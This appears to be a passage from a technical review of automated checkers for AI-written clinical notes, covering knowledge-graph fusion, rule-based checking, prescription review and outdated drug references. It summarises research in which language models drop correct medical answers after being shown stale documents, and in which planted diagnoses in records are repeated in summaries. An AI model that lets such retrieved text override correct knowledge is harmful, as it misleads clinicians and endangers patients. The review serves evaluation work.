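In CuraView, an LLM reads the patient's record and extracts entities such as diagnoses, medications and test results, along with the links between them. For one patient, the first version of this step produced 240 entities in seven unconnected parts, with three separate entries for the patient. Revised instructions reduced the output to 58 entities in a single connected graph.

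To check a sentence, the system finds the 20 most relevant entities, adds those directly linked to them, and gives this evidence to the judge. The judge then assigns one of four grades:

- E1: the record explicitly supports the sentence.
- E2: the support is indirect, as when a patient on long-term metformin has no recorded diagnosis of diabetes.
- E3: the record does not support the sentence but does not contradict it either.
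- E4: the record contradicts the sentence.

The system flags grades E3 and E4. Because the two grades are separate, a hospital can show contradictions immediately and leave unsupported statements for a slower review.

An LLM created the test errors by rewriting sentences from real hospital summaries, for instance by changing pneumonia to tuberculosis or 81 mg of aspirin to 325 mg. The program that planted the errors also recorded where they were, which supplied the labels. The best judge, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that the researchers had trained on errors of the same kind, caught 90.9% of the contradictions, and 76.5% of its contradiction flags were correct. These figures give an F1 score of 0.831, where

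F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall).

For contradictions and unsupported statements together, F1 was 0.823.

Ye and colleagues credit much of this performance to the graph and report that two simpler methods scored 0.639 and 0.631. But those methods used a different judge, Qwen3-Plus. With that judge, CuraView scored 0.658 for contradictions and unsupported statements together, so the graph added only about 0.02 over ordinary text retrieval. Most of the remaining gap comes from the choice of judge and its training.

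### Planted errors and invented facts

Most of CuraView's planted errors are easier to refute than facts a model invents on its own. If a program changes pneumonia to tuberculosis, the correct diagnosis is still in the record and contradicts the new one. But an operation that a model invents has no correct version in the record, so the checker has to infer the error from the operation's absence.

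CuraView did badly on invented facts, with an F1 score of 0.111 after training, the lowest of the seven error types. The score may understate how well it detects them, since an invented fact that it caught but assigned to the wrong type may count as a miss. Still, CuraView had little training on invented facts, which made up fewer than 5% of the planted errors in its training data.

The mix of error types was very different when Ye and colleagues ran CuraView on real model output. They had Meditron-7B, a medical language model, write summaries for 25 patients. CuraView flagged 45 of the 154 sentences and classed 38 of those 45 (84%) as invented facts, the kind of error on which it had scored worst.

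No clinician checked the 45 flags, so nobody knows how many marked invented facts. Some may reflect gaps in the graph. According to the description of the data, the graph draws on diagnosis codes, emergency department stays and triage measurements, while the full discharge record served mainly as a reference for planting errors. A summary of a hospital stay would contain many facts that this graph lacks.

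In one published example, CuraView mistakenly graded a sentence E3. The sentence correctly stated that a patient had received an intravenous infusion for dehydration, but the procedure records had no entry for the infusion, and only the discharge instructions implied it.

The graph does not solve the problem with dates either. Without a date, a link recording that a doctor prescribed a drug cannot show whether the patient still takes it. Training barely changed the F1 score for time errors, from 0.632 to 0.625. Ye and colleagues list timestamped links as future work.

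### Rules instead of a language model

Zeba and colleagues wanted a checker whose every decision a person could trace. Their program turns each claim in the summary and in the record into four fields,

p = (e, a, v, t),

where e is the clinical entity, a the attribute, v the value and t the time. A prescription might become metoprolol, dosage, 50 mg daily, at discharge. The program uses SNOMED CT, RxNorm and a vocabulary of laboratory tests to give each entity a standard name. Smaller language models, which compare texts but don't generate them, then find the record's most similar claim.

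The program uses rules to test whether the two claims are compatible. These rules detect reversed negations, different numbers or units, events in the wrong order, and states that cannot occur together, such as being intubated and breathing room air unaided. Other rules flag missing information, such as a summary that mentions pneumonia but not antibiotics. The program labels a claim that fails any check "Not Supported" and names the check, so a clinician can see at once that the problem is, for example, a number.

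The researchers tested the checker on summaries of MIMIC-III patients. They describe no planting of errors, so the errors were presumably the summarising model's own. They report an F1 score of 0.856, but this measures how well the checker recognises supported claims. The published rates give the following counts:

| | Labelled supported | Labelled unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Checker: Supported | 2,340 | 288 |
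| Checker: Not Supported | 502 | 656 |

The checker missed 288 of the 944 unsupported claims, nearly a third, and 502 of its 1,158 flags were false. Its F1 score on unsupported claims was 0.62. Its overall accuracy was 79%, but a program that marked every claim as supported would have reached 75%.

Even these results may somewhat overstate the checker's performance, because a clinician set the labels by reviewing the checker's own verdicts. Zeba and colleagues also say their checker outperforms earlier systems, the best of which had an accuracy of 78.6%. That figure comes from work on *DOSSIER*, a system that tries to prove or refute a claim by returning the relevant rows of a patient's data tables. This is a different task, so a lead of half a percentage point is little evidence that the new checker is better.

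The design suggests several causes for the false flags. The rule about pneumonia and antibiotics can reject a correct diagnosis because the summary leaves out the treatment, which treats an omission as an unsupported claim. Matching each claim to a single entry in the record can also cause false flags. If a patient's creatinine, a measure of kidney function, was 2.1 on Monday and 1.2 on Thursday, a summary may correctly give 1.2. If the program compares that with Monday's entry and misses the difference in dates, it will flag the correct value.

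The program also wrongly flags true statements when the record is incomplete. If a patient mentioned a penicillin allergy an hour ago and it isn't in the record yet, the program marks it Not Supported, the same verdict it gives to a wrong dose. Adding a "not found in the record" verdict would be simple, because the program already computes how similar the closest entry is. The clinician would then know to ask the patient about the allergy instead of deleting it.

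## Checking claims against a medical knowledge graph

A patient's record contains facts about one person, but a program can use a knowledge graph to check claims about medicine in general, such as whether a drug is safe for children. In *MedRAGChecker*, Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026) built a checker that compares each claim with retrieved text and with such a graph, then combines the two results. They tested it on answers to medical questions, not on clinical notes, so its error rates don't apply to notes. Its method of combining the results could work for notes, but the same problems could arise when the graph lacks a fact. With one graph, the share of a model's claims that the checker marked as contradicted rose from 14.6% to 27.3%.

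### Two scores for each claim

Three medical language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters used retrieved passages to answer questions from four public collections. A checker then split each answer into atomic claims, each with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "ibuprofen, may cause, stomach bleeding".

The text score, p, is the estimated probability that the passages entail the claim. It comes from a group of small models trained to imitate GPT-4.1's verdicts. These models were weak at recognising contradictions, with an F1 score of 0.41 against GPT-4.1's labels.

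To compute the graph score, g, the program first has to find the claim's subject and object in the graph, a step called entity linking. Ji and colleagues tried two graphs. DRKG, which its developers built to find new uses for existing drugs, has about 97,000 entities and 5.8 million links, and the program searches it for matching names. BioPortal is an online hub of biomedical ontologies, including SNOMED CT and RxNorm. For BioPortal, the program rates each candidate match by

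link score = 0.3 · name similarity + 0.5 · similarity of meaning + 0.2 · synonym match

and accepts the best one if it scores at least 0.5. A brand name that resembles nothing in the ontologies and has no synonym entry would need a perfect score for meaning. Such a name would probably remain unlinked. The checker then ignores the graph and uses the text score alone, which is a sensible response to a missing drug.

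Wrong links are more dangerous because the checker treats them like correct ones. When annotators reviewed 100 claims linked to DRKG, the program had found the right subject in 78% and the right object in 76%, so at least 24 claims had a wrong entity. *Aligning Multimodal Patient Evidence with Biomedical Knowledge Graphs for Clinical LLMs* (2026) suggests how much wrong links could reduce accuracy. Without a graph, a model correctly answered 92.5% of questions about which diseases a drug treats. Its accuracy fell to 69.6% when it received graph facts that belonged to a different question.

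The two graphs also need different scoring methods. For DRKG, the program uses TransE, which represents each entity and relation as a list of numbers. Training adjusts the numbers so that, for a true fact, the subject plus the relation comes close to the object. If d is the remaining distance, the TransE score is

1 / (1 + eᵈ),

and g is a weighted average of this score and a measure of how well the names match. For BioPortal, g is the highest of three values: 0.9 if the ontologies record a direct relation between the two entities, 0.8 if a mapping between ontologies connects them, and 0.2 to 0.7 if they share a broader category.

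### Combining the scores

The checker converts both scores to log-odds, logit(x) = ln(x/(1 − x)), which are zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below. It then takes a weighted average and converts the result back to a probability:

f = σ(β · logit(p) + (1 − β) · logit(g)).

The weight β sets how much the text counts. The checker uses this formula only if g is below 0.3 and p is above 0.7, a rule that Ji and colleagues call selective gating. Otherwise, f = p.

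The published example is the false claim that aspirin is safe for children with viral infections. Aspirin can cause Reye's syndrome, a rare but dangerous illness, in these children. The retrieved passages do not mention the syndrome, and the text score is 0.93. The graph score is 0.05, so the gate applies. The log-odds of the text and graph scores are 2.59 and −2.94, and the published combined score is 0.18, so the method correctly rejects the claim.

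A result of 0.18 implies a text weight of about 0.26, since 0.26 × 2.59 − 0.74 × 2.94 ≈ −1.5. But the paper recommends a text weight of 0.7 and accepts claims that score 0.5 or above. With that weight, the aspirin claim scores 0.72 and passes. It would be rejected only if its graph score were below about 0.0024. A hospital using the recommended settings would therefore not get the protection shown in the example.

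### What happened with each graph

DRKG contained 62.7% of the entity pairs in the claims, and BioPortal contained 94.2%. The table shows the share of claims that the checker marked as contradicted, which Ji and colleagues call the hallucination rate. This rate leaves out claims that the passages neither support nor contradict. Such claims would count as unsupported in a clinical note.

| Model that wrote the answers | Text only | With DRKG | With BioPortal, no gate | With BioPortal and gate |
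|---|---|---|---|---|
| Med-Qwen2-7B | 20.7% | 10.4% | 20.8% | 9.1% |
| Med42-Llama3-8B | 24.3% | 25.7% | 24.8% | 22.4% |
| Meditron3-8B | 14.6% | 27.3% | 15.7% | 13.5% |
| Average | 19.9% | 21.1% | 20.4% | 15.0% |

Ji and colleagues attribute the increase for Meditron3 to false contradictions caused by gaps in DRKG. In one case, DRKG lacked the relevant pair for a true claim about ibuprofen's effects on the stomach and gut, and the checker marked the claim as contradicted. The checker accepted the same claim when it used BioPortal.

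This explanation does not account for Med-Qwen2, whose rate halved with the same incomplete graph. The answers were the same in every column, so their true error rate stayed the same and only the checker's count changed. Without verified labels for the claims, the table can't show whether the extra contradictions flagged for Meditron3 were false, or whether those no longer flagged for Med-Qwen2 were real errors.

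The paper's introduction suggests a larger effect of coverage, with rates of 34.2% for DRKG and 25.2% for BioPortal. The 34.2% matches the average of four models. One of them, PMC-LLaMA-13B, had a rate of 73.4% with DRKG, and the researchers excluded it from the main comparison because the program extracted too few usable claims from its answers. The published tables contain no BioPortal result for this model, so the 25.2% can't be confirmed from them.

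For the three main models, the fairest comparison is between the two graphs without the gate, where the averages are 21.1% and 20.4%. Even this 0.7-point difference may not come from coverage, because the graphs also contain different kinds of facts and use different linking and scoring methods. A better test would remove entries from one graph at random and leave everything else unchanged.

*Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test of FAITH, the team's own checker, which uses the UMLS. Deleting a random 20% of the concepts made FAITH's results worse, and so did adding 20% more links at random. This is better evidence that gaps in the graph make checking worse, although it too comes from medical question answering.

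### A missing link is not a contradiction

Coverage here counts only entities, so a graph can cover both ibuprofen and stomach bleeding without containing a link between them. If either entity is missing, the checker relies on the text, so the graph can't produce a false contradiction. The damage must therefore come from claims whose entities the program did find. In those cases, the graph lacks the link or gives it a low score, or the program found the wrong entity.

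The survey *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026) points out that if a graph may be incomplete, an empty result does not establish that a claim is false. The BioPortal score does not distinguish missing evidence from contradicting evidence. Its formula takes the highest of three signs of a connection and has no term for a conflict, so a low score mainly means that the program found little or nothing. Ji and colleagues nevertheless describe a low score as confident evidence of conflict.

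A complete graph can cause the same problem if the checker receives only part of it. *Aligning Multimodal Patient Evidence with Biomedical Knowledge Graphs for Clinical LLMs* tested this with PrimeKG, a large biomedical graph that lists a median of 43 side effects per drug. The model recognised 48.3% of the true relations when it received at most 12 links per question, and 91.1% when it received the complete lists. The short lists left out the relevant side effect in 78% of the cases where the drug had it, and the model seems to have treated the omission as evidence that the drug did not. Warning the model that the list might be incomplete helped with one of three types of question and made no difference to the other two.

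VeriFact limits how many facts it retrieves, which creates the same risk. Querying a graph directly for the specific drug and side effect would avoid the cut-off.

### What the gate repairs

Without the gate, a weak graph score can override a reasonable text score. Suppose the text score is 0.75 and the program finds only a distant shared category, for a graph score of 0.35. With the text weight from the aspirin example, the combined score is 0.46 and the checker rejects the claim. With the gate, 0.35 is not low enough to count, so the score stays at 0.75.

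The gate also prevents a high graph score from getting a claim accepted when the text doesn't support it. In the earlier example, the draft says that a diabetic man takes metformin when he does not. The transcript might give this claim a text score of 0.10, while the well-known link between metformin and diabetes gives it a graph score of 0.90. Ungated fusion with the same weight gives 0.74 and accepts the false claim, whereas the gate leaves the score at 0.10.

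However, the gate fails if a graph gives nearly every claim a low score. The TransE score can't exceed 0.5, even for a perfect match, and it falls below 0.3 once the distance passes 0.85. Good name matches can raise the final graph score, but Ji and colleagues acknowledge that the raw scores tend to cluster in a narrow low range. If almost all of them are below 0.3, the gate penalises nearly every claim that the text strongly supports and no longer separates suspicious claims from ordinary ones.

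A claim with a higher text score can therefore fail while one with a lower text score passes. Suppose both claims have a graph score of 0.05, and the weight is the same as in the aspirin example. A claim with a text score of 0.95 ends up at 0.20 and fails, but a claim with a text score of 0.69 is below the gate's threshold, so it keeps that score and passes.

Ji and colleagues recommend rescaling the graph scores so that the lowest in a development set becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. This removes the ceiling of 0.5, but a true fact that the graph lacks will still score near the bottom. The main results table has no gated row for DRKG, the graph that most needs the repair.

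The table's gated results are also hard to reconcile with the gating rule. The gate either lowers a claim's text score or leaves it unchanged, so it can never make a claim look better supported than the text alone does. Yet the checker accepted a larger share of claims for all three models than it did in the text-only setting, with Med-Qwen2's share rising from 62.3% to 69.6%. Some other difference, such as a different acceptance threshold, must have contributed, so the fall in the average contradiction rate from 19.9% to 15.0% does not isolate the gate's effect.

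### The comparison with human judgement

Ji and colleagues also asked two annotators to judge 86 claims whose verdicts were supposed to have changed when the graph was added. The combined method agreed with the annotators on 69.8% of the claims and the text-only method on 63.4%. The difference is five or six claims, and the researchers call it descriptive.

The two percentages can't both be right if every verdict changed. When one method accepts a claim and the other doesn't, at most one of them can match the annotators, so the two rates can't add up to more than 100%, but they total 133.2%. Either both methods gave the same verdict on at least 33.2% of the claims, or the researchers measured agreement in some other way.

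The comparison is also limited because the annotators were instructed to judge each claim only by the retrieved passages. This tests faithfulness to the passages, whereas the graph is meant to supply knowledge that the passages lack. In the aspirin example, an annotator who followed the instructions might accept the claim because the passages seem to support it, and a checker that correctly used the graph to reject the claim would be marked wrong. The annotators could also sometimes see the graph fact that the program had found, which may have influenced them. Testing whether the graph makes the checker more accurate would require clinicians to judge the same claims with full access to medical references.

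### Reporting the missing facts separately

FAITH handles missing entities more cautiously. If it can't match both of a claim's entities to the UMLS, it marks the claim "unverifiable" and excludes it from the score. For other claims, it searches for the shortest chain of links between the two entities and compares the relations along that chain with the relation in the claim. Scores run from −1 to 1, and negative scores indicate a conflict with the graph.

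Zhou and colleagues asked 20 British clinicians to rate answers to 16 medical questions. FAITH's scores correlated with their ratings at 0.696, higher than any other automatic measure tested. It was less good at finding individual errors. When clinicians had marked the most incorrect claim in an answer, FAITH identified it with a precision of 0.65 and a recall of 0.59.

A score that leaves out unverifiable claims can look more complete than it is. If FAITH can check only four of an answer's ten claims, the score covers only those four. A clinician would need to see the other six, especially since they are likely to include claims about new or unusual drugs.

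*TripleCheck* (González, Boldsen and Hangelbroek) describes a program that checks each claim against both the retrieved text and a biomedical graph, and highlights which statements have support and a traceable origin. For a clinical note, showing the two results side by side seems better than combining them into one score, because a doctor can see what to check from "The patient said this, but the graph has no record of this use" but not from a score of 0.20.

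### Checking prescriptions against package inserts

General medical knowledge was much more useful in a study of prescriptions at a Shanghai hospital. In *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) had the open model Qwen3-14B look for problems in 213 prescriptions. It reviewed each one twice, once from its own knowledge and once with the relevant parts of the drugs' package inserts in its prompt.

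The inserts came from a database of 583 entries, with separate fields for approved uses, dosage, contraindications, interactions and precautions for groups such as children. The software looked up each entry by the drug's code in the hospital system instead of searching for similar text. If a code had no match, the software would display a notice to the pharmacist that it had added no information. The study did not test this safeguard, because the database covered every drug in the sample.

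Senior pharmacists counted a hallucination whenever the model's statement of a problem contradicted the insert or established clinical guidance. The model's reviews contained hallucinations for 42 prescriptions without the inserts and 10 with them. The model raised almost as many alerts with the inserts as without them (94 compared with 101), so raising fewer alerts does not fully explain the improvement. For 33 prescriptions, only the review without inserts had a hallucination, and for one, only the review with them did.

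| Type of hallucination | Without inserts | With inserts |
|---|---|---|
| Drug interaction | 16 | 8 |
| Dose or approved use | 26 | 2 |

The inserts nearly eliminated errors about doses and approved uses but only halved those about interactions. The model can check a dose against one insert, but it has to combine information from several to check an interaction, and most of the remaining errors involved prescriptions with more than two drugs. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model still goes beyond the inserts when their contents overlap. Looking up drug pairs in a table might work better, but a missing pair would not prove that the combination is safe. The sample contained no clinically significant interaction, so the study can't show whether the model would have caught one.

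Without the model, two junior pharmacists found 34 of the 62 prescriptions that an expert panel considered inappropriate. With the model's alerts, they found 61. They rejected 10 of the model's 15 false alarms but accepted the other 5.

### Prescribing advice and what the patient takes

Package inserts suit the task of checking whether a prescription is appropriate because they list the normal dose and approved uses, which apply to most patients. But the system had no access to a patient's allergies, earlier medication or kidney function, and a normal dose can be too high for someone whose kidneys are failing.

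A clinical note has to record what the patient takes, whether or not it is appropriate. In the Shanghai sample, experts judged 62 of the 213 prescriptions (29%) inappropriate, 51 of them because the drug did not suit the recorded diagnosis. Notes that accurately listed all 62 would be faithful. A gate that deleted every statement in conflict with good prescribing practice would remove this true information, which the next doctor most needs to know. The rate may be lower elsewhere, but the gate would still delete accurate records of inappropriate prescriptions.

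Off-label prescribing, the use of a drug for a disease outside its official approval, creates a similar conflict even when the treatment is reasonable. According to *LABEL* (2026), PrimeKG has 9,388 links between drugs and approved uses but only 2,568 for off-label uses. Hetionet, another biomedical graph, has 755 links for drugs that treat a disease and 390 for drugs that relieve its symptoms. A gate based on either graph could reject a correct entry about an unusual treatment because the graph lacks a link for it. A graph can also be wrong because it contains facts that are no longer true.

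If a chatbot recommends aspirin for a child with flu, a checker should block the advice. But if a mother tells a doctor that she has already given her son aspirin, the note must include it. Because the transcript supports the statement but the graph points to a danger, the selective gate could mark it as unsupported. Deleting it would hide the risk of Reye's syndrome from clinicians who treat the boy later. For notes, it is safer to keep or remove each statement based on the transcript or patient record, and to show the doctor any conflict with the graph as a separate warning.

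## When the record or the drug reference is out of date

Checking a draft against the patient's record works only if the record is right. As AI tools write more of the notes, their errors become part of the record used for the next summary. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, planted AI-written text in the records of 300 hospital admissions and had seven models summarise them. When one note raised an unsupported diagnosis as a possibility, the main model in the test repeated it in 16% to 25% of its summaries.

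Medical references can also be out of date. Models often follow an outdated recommendation even when they would have answered correctly without it, and a drug list that lacks recent drugs leads a checker to flag true statements.

### AI-written summaries in the record

The records came from MIMIC-III, whose notes predate language models, so the researchers could compare each altered record with one that contained no AI text. The summarising models received every pre-discharge note in chronological order and wrote the Brief Hospital Course. These models were three Gemma 4 models from Google, two Llama models, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, and Qwen3.8-27B, which also wrote the planted text.

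The first experiment tested "note bloat", the build-up of repetitive text in a record. At random points between the notes, the researchers inserted AI-written summaries of the notes up to that point. For the inserted text to make up a share d of the final record, a record of W words needs

dW / (1 − d)

extra words. A record of 6,000 words therefore needs 2,000 more to reach 25%, or about ten summaries of 200 words. The researchers tried seven shares between 5% and 50%. For comparison, they filled the same positions with equal amounts of text copied from the clinicians' own notes, or with boilerplate.

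The table shows how summaries from the main reader, a Gemma model with 26 billion parameters, changed with AI-written text instead of copied problem lists and similar sections.

| Change in the reader's summary | 10% inserted | 25% inserted | 50% inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of claims | +2.0 | +4.1 | +5.4 |
| Share of claims that the clinician's summary supports (percentage points) | −1.2 | −3.7 | −3.5 |
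| Share of claims that it contradicts (percentage points) | −0.1 | −0.3 | +0.6 |
| Accuracy rating by an LLM judge (1 to 5) | +0.11 | −0.11 | −0.37 |

The judge compared each claim with the clinician's own summary, not with the notes, so a true detail that the clinician had left out counted as unsupported. Most of the change came from such extra details, so these figures don't show that the reader invented more. Contradictions and the accuracy rating got measurably worse only when half the record was AI text.

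With 25% inserted text, overlap in wording with the clinicians' summaries fell slightly for all seven readers, by 0.66 to 1.13 points. For the main reader, the drop was about half the usual difference between two runs on the same record. Overlap hardly changed when Qwen only reworded the copied notes, so the drop came from the content of the AI summaries rather than their style.

### A faithful summary of a wrong record

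The second experiment tested "diagnostic overcall", in which an AI tool records an unconfirmed diagnosis that the evidence does not support and that a clinician would have left out. For each admission, the researchers chose a diagnosis that appeared in neither the patient's codes nor the notes. Some of these diagnoses often accompany the patient's main illness, and others rarely do. Qwen first rephrased one passage of a note without changing its content, to make the control record. It then added the diagnosis to that passage as something the care team suspected or could not exclude.

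The researchers counted only the repetitions that the added words had caused. If m is 1 when a summary mentions the diagnosis as possible or confirmed, and 0 otherwise, the rate over n admissions is

(1/n) Σ m(altered record) · [1 − m(control record)].

The main reader's rate was 24.6% for related diagnoses and 16.1% for unrelated ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The five other readers' rates ranged from 5.8% to 31.2% for related diagnoses and from 2.5% to 23.9% for unrelated ones. The wording of the planted text may also matter. Nemotron wrote much shorter additions than Qwen, and the main reader repeated Nemotron's about half as often.

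The summaries nearly always still described the diagnosis as possible, and at most 0.6% presented it as confirmed. The models had instructions to write only from the notes and to keep any expression of doubt, so they were supposed to repeat the diagnosis as a possibility. The two Gemma models with the highest accuracy ratings on the original records also repeated the most planted diagnoses, while Nemotron, which had the lowest rating, repeated the fewest. A hospital therefore can't expect a better summariser to solve this problem.

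A checker that compares the summary with the record would mark the diagnosis as supported. Measures of overall quality also failed to detect the error. Of 70 comparisons between summaries of altered and control records, only two showed a measurable difference, fewer than expected by chance.

One of the researchers, a clinician, reviewed 24 pairs of summaries without knowing which came from the altered record. He considered only 14 of the 24 planted diagnoses overcalls and found most of the others reasonable for the patient, so the rates above don't measure unsupported diagnoses alone. Seven of the 14 had reached the summary, and he thought five of those would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment. Half of these pairs contained a repeated diagnosis by design, so seven in 14 doesn't show how often summaries repeat an overcall.

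Liu and colleagues tested only a single round of copying. They did not test what happens over several rounds, when each AI summary feeds into the next, or whether a possibility is eventually recorded as a diagnosis. The planted text was also artificial, and about 95% of Qwen's additions used the exact title of a billing code, which clinicians seldom do.

The best time to catch an overcall is when the AI tool first writes it, because no earlier note mentions the diagnosis. Later, a checker would have to trace the diagnosis back to the note where it first appeared and look for evidence there. The checker should not treat an AI summary as independent support, since five summaries that repeat one mistaken note add no evidence.

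### A drug the patient no longer takes

A record can also mislead a checker even if every note in it was correct when written. Suppose a woman with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, started taking warfarin in 2021 to prevent blood clots. On 3 March 2026, her doctor replaces it with apixaban, which serves the same purpose. Twelve old notes list warfarin and two new ones list apixaban. In June, a model drafts a note that lists warfarin as a current medication.

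A checker that ignores dates finds twelve notes that support the claim and passes it. If it retrieves only the ten most similar facts, all ten may come from the old notes, and the judge never receives the one that records the switch. The checker would also pass a draft that lists both drugs, since each has support somewhere in the record. A doctor who believed that draft might think she was at high risk of bleeding, and one who believed the first draft might prescribe warfarin again on top of the apixaban.

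Trusting the newest note is not a safe rule either. In April, a hospital letter might copy her old medication list, so that the latest mention of warfarin is more recent than the switch. The program needs the dates on which she started and stopped the drug, as well as the date of each note. A claim that she takes a drug on day t then has support only if

start ≤ t < stop.

The stop date for warfarin is 3 March, so the program rejects the claim in June. It can still accept "took warfarin until March 2026", which is true and may help the next doctor.

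The program can recognize that a drug was stopped only if someone recorded the stop date. If the doctor prescribed apixaban without recording that the warfarin had stopped, the program would accept both drugs. A separate rule could detect two blood thinners on the same list, but it couldn't determine which one the patient takes, so the program would have to prompt the clinician for the answer.

Giving a language model the dates may not be enough. VeriFact's judge, for instance, seemed to make little use of them. Research on outdated medical guidance suggests that models need more explicit information.

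### Models that follow outdated guidance

Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 cases in which official guidance changed, 87 of them medical. For example, doctors once routinely prescribed beta-blockers after a heart attack even if the heart still pumped normally, but newer guidance has withdrawn or narrowed that advice. The researchers took the questions a model answered correctly without help, then showed it one document with the old recommendation.

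With no instruction about how to use the document, a small Qwen model abandoned 37% of its correct answers to the medical questions, and a small Llama model abandoned 30%. When prompted to follow the document if it conflicted with their prior knowledge, they abandoned 75% and 66%. The larger versions of the two models abandoned even more under that instruction, 85% and 91%. GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers when given an outdated document.

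The higher figures partly measure how well the models followed the prompt's instructions. But checkers of clinical notes receive similar instructions. The judge in *AgenticSum*, for example, is not allowed to use any clinical knowledge of its own. That is sensible for facts about a patient, but it leaves the judge unable to detect when a reference is out of date.

In another test, Ahmed and colleagues kept the old document the same and changed only the date of the question, so that the advice was valid in one version and out of date in the other. When given only dates, two models with about 70 billion parameters switched to the new answer in just 6 and 7 of 50 cases. When told when the old advice had stopped applying, they switched in 47 to 50. Models a tenth that size improved much less. If the same holds for patient records, a checker should receive "warfarin, stopped 3 March 2026" rather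 than just "warfarin, from a note dated 12 January".

A model may also combine old and new advice incorrectly. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models an earlier recommendation and evidence from the updated guideline. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised 98.0% of 1,709 changes but fully incorporated only 77.9% of them into its answers. Two clinicians reviewed 300 answers from a small Qwen model and found 144 incomplete, but only 61 of those clinically incorrect.

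Zeng and colleagues also told the small model to prioritize the new evidence. The share of answers that kept outdated content fell from 5.9% to 4.3%, but the share that fully included the change rose only from 58.5% to 59.3%.

Without a document, models rely on what they learned in training. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, wrote 721 multiple-choice questions about guidelines that had changed. GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 70.7% of the time and the outdated one 15.1%. Models did far worse when asked what an earlier guideline had recommended, which someone would need to know to judge an old treatment decision. Search tools changed accuracy by −3.2 to +5.6 percentage points on current guidance and by +2.2 to +14.1 points on earlier guidance.

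Older models were better at accepting current advice than at rejecting outdated advice. *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o accepted 90% of current recommendations but rejected only 39.5% of outdated ones. The researchers invented the outdated recommendations, so these may differ from real superseded advice. Retrieving current guidance made two small models worse at rejecting outdated advice. Combining retrieval with preference training gave the best overall results.

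None of these tests used clinical notes, so they don't show how many errors an outdated reference would cause in a note. They also didn't test changed drug labels, which Zeng and colleagues leave to future work along with other safety warnings. A researcher could do this with existing data by giving a checker last year's label and this year's, then counting how many verdicts change. *Development of a European Union Time-Indexed Reference Dataset* (2026) tracks additions of side effects to European drug labels from 1995 to 2025. In *PVLens*, Painter, Powell and Bate (2025) describe SIDER, a database of side effects, as outdated and static, and extract side effects from current US labels instead.

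Even a current guideline can't show which drugs a patient takes. A checker that used the new advice on beta-blockers might flag as an error a correct entry saying that a man still takes one.

### How current the official lists are

Drug names and medical concepts change too, so the age of a list matters even if it contains no treatment advice. The US National Library of Medicine publishes the full RxNorm list on the first Monday of each month, or on Tuesday if Monday is a federal holiday, according to the NLM Technical Bulletin (2020). Weekly updates add newly approved drugs, according to the Bulletin's *RxNorm Now Issued in Weekly and Monthly Releases* (2008). The most recent full release in the library's *RxNorm Files* (2026) is dated 2 November 2026.

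A hospital can install every release on time and still have an outdated drug list. The National Library of Medicine (2025) produced no monthly release in November 2025 and no weekly ones in October or November. Eight weeks passed between the full releases of 6 October and 1 December. The December release still contained some older components, including a drug classification from February.

SNOMED International has published the international edition of SNOMED CT monthly since January 2022 (SNOMED International, *The SNOMED CT International Edition to be published on first day*, 2023), though members may keep to a twice-yearly schedule (SNOMED International, *Frequent releases of SNOMED CT International Edition support greater interoperability*, 2022). The US edition still appears only in March and September, and the September 2026 edition uses international content from July (National Library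 of Medicine, 2026). A concept added to the international edition in August would therefore normally reach American users seven months later, in March.

These are the shortest possible delays. A vendor that updates its product once a year adds up to another twelve months.

### A drug-list gate and 1,000 claims

A made-up example shows how gaps in a drug list affect a gate that flags any drug not on the list. Suppose a batch of notes contains 1,000 claims about drugs, 980 true and 20 false. The list is missing the drugs named in 5% of the true claims. Of the false claims, 15 name a listed drug that the patient doesn't take, and 5 name an unlisted drug.

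| | Gate passes | Gate flags | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims | 931 | 49 | 980 |
| False claims | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 946 | 54 | 1,000 |

The gate catches a quarter of the errors, and only 5 of its 54 flags (9%) are correct. Automatically deleting every flagged claim would remove 49 true statements along with 5 false ones, and would lower the error rate only from 2.0% to 1.6%.

The missing drugs are likely to be new, foreign or rarely used, and the next doctor is least likely to guess those.

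Real lists can have larger gaps than 5%. In an early attempt to link patient records to medical databases, *PDD Graph* (2017) matched 83.4% of the drug records in MIMIC-III to DrugBank, a public drug database. Some of the failures were not due to outdated data. For example, DrugBank did not classify normal saline as a drug, although hospitals use it routinely. If 16.6% of the true claims failed to match, the gate would wrongly flag 163 of them, and only 3% of its flags would be correct.

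A perfect list would remove all the false flags but still miss the 15 errors that name listed drugs, such as the nifedipine that replaced ibuprofen in the census of scribes.

### A gate that puts unknown terms in a queue

*PIA* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a more careful way to handle unknown terms. The PIA system stores facts from people's conversations with a health assistant run by the South Korean internet company NAVER. It saves a test result only if the test's name exactly matches an entry in a medical dictionary, which has 4,494 names for 319 tests. A name that nearly matches goes into a queue, and reviewers can later add it to the dictionary.

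Because PIA uses exact matching, it returns no result when someone asks about a test or drug that the store does not contain, rather than the most similar one. However, a true result under an unfamiliar name stays out of the store until someone has reviewed it. In a clinical note, leaving it out would be an omission, so a scribe should keep the statement in the draft and mark it for review.

The dictionary has a version number. When the versions don't match, PIA does not add medical information to a result, such as its standard name or normal range. This keeps PIA from mixing two editions, but it doesn't ensure that either is current.

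PIA also stores the date of an event separately from the date the user mentioned it, and leaves the event date empty if the user gives none. Fixed rules, not a language model, calculate the dates. If a user says they started a ten-day supply of a drug yesterday, PIA calculates when the supply should run out. This would help with the warfarin problem, although an expected end date doesn't prove that the patient has stopped taking the drug.

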